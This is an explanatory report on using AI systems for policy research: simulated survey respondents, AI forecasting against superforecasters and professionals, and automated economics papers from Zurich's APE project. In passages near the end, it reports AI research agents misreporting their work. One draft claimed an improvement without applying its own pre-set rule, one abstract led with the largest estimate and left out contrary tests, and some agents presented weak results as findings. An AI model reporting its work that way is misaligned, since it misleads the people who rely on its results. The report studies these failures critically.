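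Suppose 52% of 500 surveyed engineers support the law. The model predicts 60% for those 500 and 63% for 10,000 others. It overstates support by 8 points, but that error is in both predictions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The 3-point difference suggests that the 500 happened to include too many engineers of the sort who oppose the law. The ministry multiplies this difference by a weight, λ, and adds the result to 52%, so the estimate is 55% when λ is 1. The weight should depend on how well the model predicts which engineers say yes. If its predictions are no better than chance, λ should be 0, which leaves the estimate at 52%.

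The gain therefore depends on the correlation (ρ) between individual people's answers and the model's predictions of them, however accurate the model's averages are. With n real people and N simulated ones, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most ρ² / (1 + n/N). At a correlation of 0.20, the average for Peng and colleagues' twins, combining 1,000 real respondents with 10,000 simulated ones would give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,038 real respondents.

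Actual gains have also been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 real ones. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. In 500 trials of each of 12 experiments, at the size of the original studies, the twins never made up the missing 10%. In one experiment, the twins predicted an average effect of 0.94 standard deviations, not far from the real 0.76, but the correlation between individual twins and people in the same condition was 0.003.

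Newer models have improved more at predicting average answers than individual ones. In a study of what American Democrats and Republicans think of each other, GPT-5.4 had about half the average error of the older GPT-4.1-mini, but its correlation with individual answers was only 0.22, up from 0.19. The largest reduction in variance from any of the six models was 6.9%, and that required choosing λ with all the human data. When Wang and colleagues chose λ from fewer real answers and applied the correction to a different sample, the simulated answers often made the estimate less precise.

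Simulated answers are so cheap that even a small gain may be worth paying for. At the Singapore study's prices, 10,000 simulated questionnaires would cost about $50. If a real interview costs $30, a gain equivalent to 38 extra respondents is worth $1,140. The ministry would still have to spend $30,000 interviewing the first thousand.

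## Forecasting events before they happen

A survey may show what people think of the accident-reporting bill, but a minister also needs to know whether parliament will pass it before the end of next year. Questions like this are a strong test because nobody knows the answer yet, so it can't have leaked to the model. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) points out that most forecasting benchmarks use past events, and so have to guard against answers that are already on the web. The study avoided this problem by asking six leading models about every match of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off.

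### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about the bill.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the bill this year? | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |
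| Will the minister still be in office in June? | 70% | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| Will the regulator publish draft rules by March? | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |

The score is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.153. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

Forecasters get the best score, on average, by giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

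ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people selected for a long record of unusually accurate forecasts), turns the Brier score into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that an infallible forecaster would score 100 on this index and someone who always said 50% would score 50. The forecaster in the table would score about 61. ForecastBench also adjusts for how hard the questions were.

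### How a forecasting system works

The simplest systems are little more than a search engine and a good prompt. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs several dozen bots of this kind. Each bot searches for news and gives a language model the results, along with the question and the exact rules for settling it. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, plus a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

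The best systems involve more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which led the benchmark in July 2026. Given the question about the bill, a system like this would first break it into smaller questions, such as whether the government has a majority and how long similar bills have taken. It would search for answers to each and discard outdated or irrelevant results. Several models would then make forecasts, and another model would use their reasoning to produce a final forecast.

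Some builders add a last step, recalibration, to correct forecasts that are consistently too confident or too cautious. Suppose that events a bot rated 90% likely happened only 75% of the time. In odds, 90% is 9 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1, so taking the square root of the odds would fix those forecasts. The same correction would turn 80% (4 to 1) into 67% (2 to 1). The builder estimates the size of the correction from questions whose outcomes are already known.

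Scaffolds have become more valuable as models have improved. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in its bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best of these simple bots came 18th out of 173. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots that spring, so building a good scaffold doesn't take a large laboratory.

Models also forecast better when given more time to reason. Metaculus ran eight models at two reasoning settings each, and every model did better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question, measured against Metaculus's other bots. Extra reasoning made almost no difference when models predicted how people would answer a survey, so forecasting may benefit more from the skills that laboratories train through code and mathematics.

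Much of forecasting is also ordinary research, which a machine can do very fast. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now thinks hard-to-explain human judgement matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. He adds that AI forecasters still fail to open some web pages, occasionally misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

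### Likely parity on ForecastBench

In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best models on ForecastBench, by a margin that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* as modest. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that several AI systems had probably caught up.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market questions" come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for those questions, and Cassi's system had become the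 first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers the second result more significant, because market questions often concern unusual events for which past data is less helpful.

The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters across both kinds of questions combined. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a shortfall at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters are better, but they don't prove equality, and 0.14 would not be surprising if a small gap remained. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

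According to Harford, the typical superforecaster later scored 68.9 on the index, and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. An automated researcher built for coding would therefore probably need a forecasting scaffold to match the best human forecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised several objections to the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are reasonable. The superforecasters competed only once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute compares the two using a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good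 Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

It also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Decision-makers are more likely to ask Good Judgment about new geopolitical situations with little data.

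### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against those prices. On resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus estimates that if nobody could beat the price, about two entries would still look this good by luck. But others had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing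 explanation.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions (August 2026) |
|---|---|
| The institute's simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first two figures are medians over many runs. These numbers are comparable only with others from the same date. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April and later fell because the pool of questions changed, even though their forecasts stayed the same.

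The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasons, so the prices didn't make the comparison unfair to them. But parity here means that both the people and the machines started from a crowd's estimate and improved on it slightly, if at all. There was often little room to improve, since half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

A ministry that asks whether its own draft rules will survive a court challenge usually has no market price to start from. Without one, the institute's simple models did hardly better than a coin toss. Cassi's system has far better research tools and would presumably do much better, but nobody can say by how much because ForecastBench hasn't tested the leading systems both with and without the price.

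Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. According to its own explanation, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The cut happened, but one decision is weak evidence. Forecasts of 100% and 92% for an event that happens differ by only 0.0064 on the Brier score.

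### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Each season, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer a set of new questions. The best bots answer the same ones. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and picks the ten bots by their scores on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

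100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

The score is 0 if the teams gave the same probability and negative if the professionals did better. For example, if the professionals gave the bill a 60% chance of passing, the bots gave it 49%, and parliament passed it, the bots would score about −20. The last column of the table translates each season's average in the same way.

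| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? | Bots' equivalent if the professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so even if the teams were equally good, chance would nearly always produce a gap at least that large. The improvement since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance, but the improvement since 2025 is large enough. The range of uncertainty for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, well above the −20 of a year earlier.

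Good Judgment wrote in a July article that professionals had led every Metaculus comparison "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of the published results until September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring figures.

The professionals still have some advantages that the averages don't show. In spring, they did better on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins tended to be larger. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Combining many weaker bots doesn't make up the difference either, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. But the bots are faster. They had an hour and a half to answer each question in spring, while the professionals had three days, so a ministry with five hundred urgent questions might have to rely on bots.

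These results answer the objection about the frozen baseline, because the professionals forecast afresh each season and answer the same questions as the bots. They also answer the objection about working alone. The professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, and Metaculus then combined their answers. (They may have used AI as well, since de Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and add to their own analysis.)

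Some of the bots' skill may still come from copying human crowds. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and its standard prompt doesn't supply a market price, but the bots search the web, where some events have betting odds.

The objection about questions applies fully to the Metaculus data. In spring, the bots had to predict how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, what petrol would cost in April, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Some of these questions matter to governments, and the topics also included geopolitics, law and elections. But Metaculus wrote the questions so that events would settle them by May, and a minister's most important questions seldom have such a deadline.

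Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup in which people and machines compete individually. A typical season has about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. Alexander later cited the cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as a case where AI forecasters equal or beat the best people. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, and the team comparison is better evidence.

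### What would happen if the law passed

To decide whether to support the bill, the minister needs conditional forecasts, such as how many serious accidents there will be if parliament passes the law and how many if it doesn't.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't say how it compared with an average intelligent person.

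Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister, because whatever makes a law pass may also affect the result. For example, parliament might be much more likely to pass the reporting law after a disaster, even if the law has no effect on accidents.

| | Serious accident this year (20% likely) | No serious accident this year (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that parliament passes the law | 80% | 10% |
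| Chance of a serious accident next year, with or without the law | 50% | 10% |

The chance of an accident next year, given that the law passes, is

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.37

The same calculation gives 0.12 if the law doesn't pass. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who took the difference between them to be the law's effect would conclude that the law triples the risk.

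Forecasters can correct this by including the cause in the condition. Among futures with an accident this year, the chance of another is 50% whether or not the law passes, so the apparent effect disappears. In real politics there may be ten such causes, which gives over a thousand combinations. No ministry could ask people to forecast them all, but an AI system could do it for a modest extra cost. According to Alexander, at least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important cause.

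Such forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two futures happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore turned to simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran two computer games and an epidemic model up to a certain point, then gave 24 language models a written report of the situation. They continued each world about a thousand times with different random events. If a city flooded in 15 of 1,000 continuations, the true probability of a flood was 1.5%. They could also make one change, such as introducing a vaccine, and run the world again.

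In one of the games, a strategy game about rival civilisations, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts of something else. When the fact made a real difference, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised by the wrong amount, and on average the revisions did not improve the forecasts. No model did as well as a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games as its forecast.

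The models did better with the epidemic. All 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine when asked how many people would catch the disease after a vaccination campaign. Without a vaccine, though, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of equations for the spread of disease. The models in these tests mostly used their lowest reasoning settings and were given only the report. An automated researcher that can write code could program the equations itself, which is one way coding skill could directly improve a policy forecast. Coding skill would be less useful for predicting how company lawyers will react to a reporting law, because nobody has reliable equations for that.

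In a small pilot from an earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts got much worse when it was told about a change to the simulated world. A meaningless condition worded the same way made almost no difference. This suggests the model could handle the wording of a conditional question but misjudged the change's effects.

Changes to the rules of a real online platform are a little closer to legislation. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrections to posts. They wrote 40 questions about five changes to the system, including one that began paying users for approved corrections. For each change, models had to predict whether measures such as the number of corrections would rise, fall or stay about the same, compared with a statistical estimate of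 what would have happened without the change. The models had some success predicting the direction of these effects. But when Fan and colleagues used language models to guide a simulation of daily activity, the simulation matched the real pattern poorly.

This is weak evidence about laws. It covers only five changes on one platform, and other events could have caused the movements. The changes took place between 2023 and 2025, so some models' training data may have included reports of them. Randomised trials are better at isolating causes, and in the economics trials described earlier, GPT-6 Astra predicted effects considerably better than simple rules did. But almost all of those trials tested schemes that researchers could assign to some people and not others, which a parliament can't easily do with a national law.

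### Rare events and distant dates

Much of AI policy is about events that are unlikely in any one year but would be very harmful. The Brier score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting such events. If a forecaster gives a probability of f to an event whose true probability is q, the expected penalty for the error is (f − q)². A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected penalty is only 0.000081, which is too small for any tournament to detect. Rare events also happen too seldom to provide many test questions.

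Simulated worlds can supply as many unlikely events as researchers need. Lee and colleagues used a city-building game with floods, fires and other disasters to ask models about 940 events with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probability averaged 1.5%, but every model overestimated the risk, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. All of the models would have scored better by answering 5% every time. If an accident would cost $1 billion, a 1.5% chance of it justifies spending up to $15 million to prevent it completely. A regulator who believed a forecast of 15% would be willing to spend up to $150 million.

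More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended partly on how the researchers asked for the forecast. The best systems might therefore do much better with a full scaffold, particularly one that recalibrates their forecasts. But recalibrating forecasts of rare events requires a large record of similar forecasts, and no such record exists for disasters caused by AI.

The errors in long-range forecasts went in the opposite direction, with models predicting too little growth. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding, such as a high estimate of a civilisation's growth. When models forecast 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded that number 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

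Forecasts of AI itself have often had this fault. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One surprise doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander cites many similar misses, though some experts he consulted don't think there is a general problem. If there is one, forecasts could be least reliable about AI progress, the subject AI governance depends on most.

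Better evidence is coming for some of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of outcomes instead of a single probability. It is also preparing a test of conditional forecasting. A large live test on legislation is still missing. Researchers could take several hundred bills before parliaments around the world and ask both AI systems and professionals to predict the same measurable result twice, once assuming that the bill passes and once assuming that it fails. They could then score the forecast whose assumption came true. This would show whether AI systems or professionals are better at conditional forecasts, but not whether the differences between the two forecasts were real effects of the laws. To test that, researchers would need laws that took effect earlier in some places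 than in others for reasons unrelated to the result, and would have to wait several years for the data.

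## Producing new policy research

Researchers often test whether a law works by comparing places that adopted it at different times. If some regions already require hospitals to report accidents, for example, comparing them with other regions could help the minister judge the bill. But somebody has to notice the opportunity, find the data and write the study. An automated researcher that could do all this would be much more useful to a ministry than one that could only rerun finished studies.

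### A thousand papers from Zurich

The main evidence comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the project began because nobody has rigorously evaluated the vast majority of the world's policies. By April 2026 the project had produced 1,000 papers.

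Claude Code running Opus 4.6 does most of the work in *Project APE*, according to Social Catalyst Lab. The agent proposes questions about the effects of real policies, and other models rank the proposals. It saves a research plan before analysing the data, and SourcePulse's *ape-papers* notes that timestamps let readers check that the plan came first. The agent then downloads public data, such as government statistics and surveys, writes a program to estimate the policy's effect, and drafts a complete paper with tables and figures. Other models referee the paper and audit the code, and the agent revises. The project reruns the finished code to check that it produces the published numbers. It uses 11 models from seven providers so that no model evaluates its own work.

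Yanagizawa-Drott says that each paper still needs some initial human input. *HLER* (2026), which describes a rival system with more human involvement, argues that APE's approach risks made-up hypotheses and weak checks on whether a study is feasible.

Each finished paper enters a tournament against other APE papers and a set of human ones. The human papers appeared in 2025 or 2026 in two leading economics journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, reads two papers at a time and picks the better one without being told which is AI-generated. The project swaps the order of the papers because model judges can favour whichever comes first. It also tells the judge to reward original questions and credible methods, even when a policy turns out to have no effect.

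The human papers are well ahead. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports standings collected on 13 April, when the 41 human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743 and the 981 AI papers with at least one match averaged 1263. On the usual Elo scale, a 480-point lead means winning about 94% of matches. The human papers' actual win rate that month was lower, at 82.9%, probably because some AI papers are much better than average.

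In February, Big Muddy Blog reported a win rate of only 3.5% for the AI papers. By April it was about 17%, but this isn't clear evidence that the papers got better, because the project had also replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

The papers in these two journals set a very demanding standard. In *Claude Code 29*, Cunningham had an agent write a complete paper on marijuana legalisation and employment in about three and a half hours, while he watched Netflix. He argues that it is fairer to judge such papers by whether they would pass the first screening at specialised journals, where most economists publish. A ministry might reasonably use a lower standard, since the alternative is often no study at all. But *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of research systems, quotes the project's own warning that nobody has peer-reviewed its papers and that they should not guide policy.

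### Bad questions or bad answers?

An AI paper could lose because its question is dull or because its answer to a good question is poor. Li (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Ideation Bottleneck* by scoring 912 APE papers and 41 human papers on their ideas and execution.

To score the ideas, Li had a language model summarize each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words. The summary covered the question, the gap in existing knowledge, the method and the claimed contribution, but not the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea belonged in the top tier of journals. To score execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full paper and rate it from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

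| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Idea** (estimated probability of top tier) | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| **Execution** (weighted average) | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why the effect occurs and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Strategy for isolating cause and effect | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
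| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 2.23 would put the average human idea above about 99% of the AI ones, and a d of 0.90 would put the average human execution above about 82%.

The AI papers did as well as the human ones on robustness checks, but they were weakest at explaining their results. Suppose a paper finds that accidents fell after hospitals had to report them. They might have fallen because staff learned from the reports, or because managers feared bad publicity. A minister considering a similar rule for AI companies would want to know which, because those companies may not learn from reports the way hospitals do, and may already get so much bad publicity that more wouldn't change what they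 do.

Only seven AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would be expected to do so, because ideas and execution were almost unrelated in Li's data. Seven good papers could still be valuable when papers are so cheap to produce, but a ministry would need a reliable way to find them among the other 905.

The AI papers also used a narrow range of methods. About 74% relied on difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that didn't. Suppose accidents per 10,000 patients fell from 50 to 42 in regions that introduced a reporting rule, and from 48 to 45 elsewhere:

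estimated effect = (42 − 50) − (45 − 48) = −5

The estimate that the rule prevented five accidents per 10,000 patients depends on the assumption that accident rates in the two groups of regions would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That assumption fails if, for instance, the regions with the rule also hired more nurses.

### What the idea score measures

Li attributes 71% of the gap between AI and human papers to ideas and 29% to execution, dividing each d by the sum of the two (2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) is 71% for ideas). These percentages don't mean that poor ideas cause 71% of the AI papers' defeats. Tournament rank was more closely related to execution (a correlation of 0.398) than to ideas (0.216), and weighting each gap by its correlation would reduce the share for ideas to roughly 57%. That figure is no more reliable, though, because the same kind of model scored execution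 and judged the tournament, which would tend to raise the correlation for execution.

The idea score also depends on journal prestige. The models that produced it learned from where past papers were published, so they may have learned what editors like as well as what is original or useful. Most of those publication decisions came from management research, not economics. The scale reserves its top tier for ideas suited to the *American Economic Review* and a few similar journals, and puts the *American Economic Journal* series in the second tier. Only nine of the 41 human papers appeared in the *Review*, but one of the two models placed 30 of the 41 (73%) in the top tier. The score may reflect something that published papers have in common besides the quality of their ideas.

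Polish could be one such thing. Economists usually rewrite an introduction many times, after seminars, after referees' reports and especially after learning the results. Once they know which part of the answer is interesting, they can make a question that sounded ordinary at the start sound inspired. Li's summaries leave out the results but keep the authors' framing, so they reflect the idea as the published paper presents it, which may be quite different from the idea the author started with.

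The project's design accounts for some of the narrowness. APE looks for policy changes that it can study with public data, and difference-in-differences is often the natural method for these. Its agents can't apply for access to confidential tax records or recruit participants for a trial. Randomised trials made up 10% of the human papers and 0.2% of the AI ones, but this difference is very weak evidence of whether a model could design one. Poor access to data may also explain part of the gap in ideas, since some excellent questions are only worth proposing if the researcher can get the records to answer them.

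Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows that instructions can strongly shape the questions an agent proposes. When told to work in computer science, GPT-6.1 Sol proposed 15 questions in one run, none about society. Seven concerned storage, compression and similar limits that the instructions had imposed on the agent's own work. Fujimura then removed the field, suggested studying societal problems with open data, and told the agent not to take its topics from its working conditions. In the next run, 14 of the 15 questions were about societal problems.

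Fujimura then ran a fixed version of the system five times and reported every result. The agent chose a question, carried out the study and revised the paper after another model reviewed it, without any research advice from people. It finished all five papers, taking between 6.5 and 11.7 working hours to reach each first draft. Two outside models found the studies sound but not very novel, with average ratings of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design.

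This supports Li's conclusion, with newer models and a different procedure. But the new procedure had its own bias, because it required a recent technology and public data to check the answers against. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data to study subjects such as wetlands and tree cover, and none of the five addresses a question like whether engineers will report accidents. The evidence that agents choose weak questions is fairly consistent, but it comes from systems that gave them a narrow choice.

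### Can models judge research?

Li and Fujimura both used models to grade the papers, as did the tournament. Model reviewers ranked the agents' work above that of human economists in Serafin Grundl's study of immigration policy, which Marginal Revolution described. But a model judge in Zurich ranks agents far below human economists, so model judges don't simply prefer writing by other models.

The two results are compatible if agents are good at answering a question but poor at choosing one, because Grundl supplied the question and the data. Another possible explanation is that Grundl's agents were compared with 146 ordinary research teams, while the Zurich agents are compared with papers selected by leading journals. To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents the questions from the journal papers and see how much of the gap disappears.

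The Zurich judging may not be truly blind either. Zampa points out that the judge's training data may have included drafts of some of the human papers. The judge could then recognise a paper, or at least its argument, without seeing the author's name.

Neither Li nor Zampa used human experts to check the model judges. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang, 2025) compares GPT-5 Pro's ratings of papers with earlier ratings by expert reviewers, who used the same criteria. The reviewers worked for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Applying this comparison to a few dozen APE papers would show whether economists also see a large gap in ideas.

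However, people are not very consistent judges of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of those accepted. A model judge that often disagreed with one human reviewer might therefore be no worse than another human.

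### Familiar subjects

Zampa asked whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. An embedding model turned the abstract of each tournament paper, and of about 1.67 million other economics papers, into a list of numbers that represents its subject. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Zampa then measured how crowded the area around each paper was:

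density = average of exp((similarity − 1) / τ) over the 100 most similar papers

Two abstracts have a similarity of 1 when the model represents them identically, and τ controls how quickly a paper's weight falls as its similarity decreases. When τ is 0.1, a paper with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 has a weight of 0.05.

For AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in density was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). For human papers, it was associated with a rating 11 points higher (−34 to 56). Zampa cautiously concludes that agents do better where there is more earlier work to follow.

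The effect is small. A 45-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of matches against an otherwise equal paper, so familiar subjects can't explain much of the 480-point gap. The judge may also just prefer familiar subjects. Zampa argues that human papers should then benefit too, and they might, because there are so few of them that a 45-point gain is well within the human interval. The difference between the AI and human papers was statistically significant on another rating, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, but not on Elo.

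If the pattern is real, it is bad news for AI governance research, where the literature is young and few laws have been in force for long. An agent studying minimum wages could imitate thousands of papers, but one studying how AI companies respond to a duty to report accidents would have far fewer to imitate, and perhaps no data to download.

### Choosing the significant results

A system that writes a thousand papers could easily report many findings that are due to chance. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If an agent tests 20 unrelated outcomes that a policy doesn't affect, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Searching through analyses for such a result and reporting it as the main finding is called p-hacking.

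Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* announces an analysis of whether the agents do this in 651 APE papers, but doesn't give the result. A common test is to look for too many results just past the threshold for significance and too few just short of it, since honest research shouldn't produce a jump there.

APE has some protection against p-hacking. Its timestamped plans make it easier to see when an agent changed the analysis, and the judge is instructed to reward credible studies that find no effect. The lab also publishes its failures. But a plan only helps if somebody compares it with the paper. In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent wrote a rule in advance for deciding whether satellite data had improved its predictions. The first draft reported the improvement without applying the rule, even though scrambled data had produced changes as large as the real data did. In another run,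 the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests with different results. The reviewing model, which had access to the full records, caught both problems, and the agent corrected them.

Even if every paper is honest and free of p-hacking, readers can create the same problem by paying attention only to significant findings. Suppose agents study 1,000 policies, of which 100 have a real effect, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find 80 of the real effects and about 45 false ones from the 900 policies that do nothing. A ministry that reads only these 125 papers will find false results in 36% of them. It would do better to treat each finding as a reason to commission a second study using different data.

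### Open-ended AI research

Agents choose poor questions in economics, and they have similar trouble in AI research, the field where they are supposed to be strongest. This suggests that the cause is not particular to the study of society.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and asked the original authors to review the results. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for computing, and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

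The agents had more trouble carrying out research than coming up with ideas. They suggested approaches much like those the authors had taken, and originality was the highest or joint highest score for both papers. But they tested those approaches on small or artificial datasets, gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When model reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing a better study.

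These failures don't fit neatly into Li's division between ideas and execution. An agent can have a good question and working code but not know what evidence would settle the question, or when to start again. The Zurich papers may have the same weakness, since a poor choice of evidence would lower their scores for data and explanation.

The model reviewers did rather well. They raised many of the problems the authors later noticed and never recommended accepting either paper. This is encouraging for the use of model judges, but it shows only that they can recognise bad research. Picking out the best of a thousand competent papers is a different task, which this result doesn't test.

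Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably didn't cause them.

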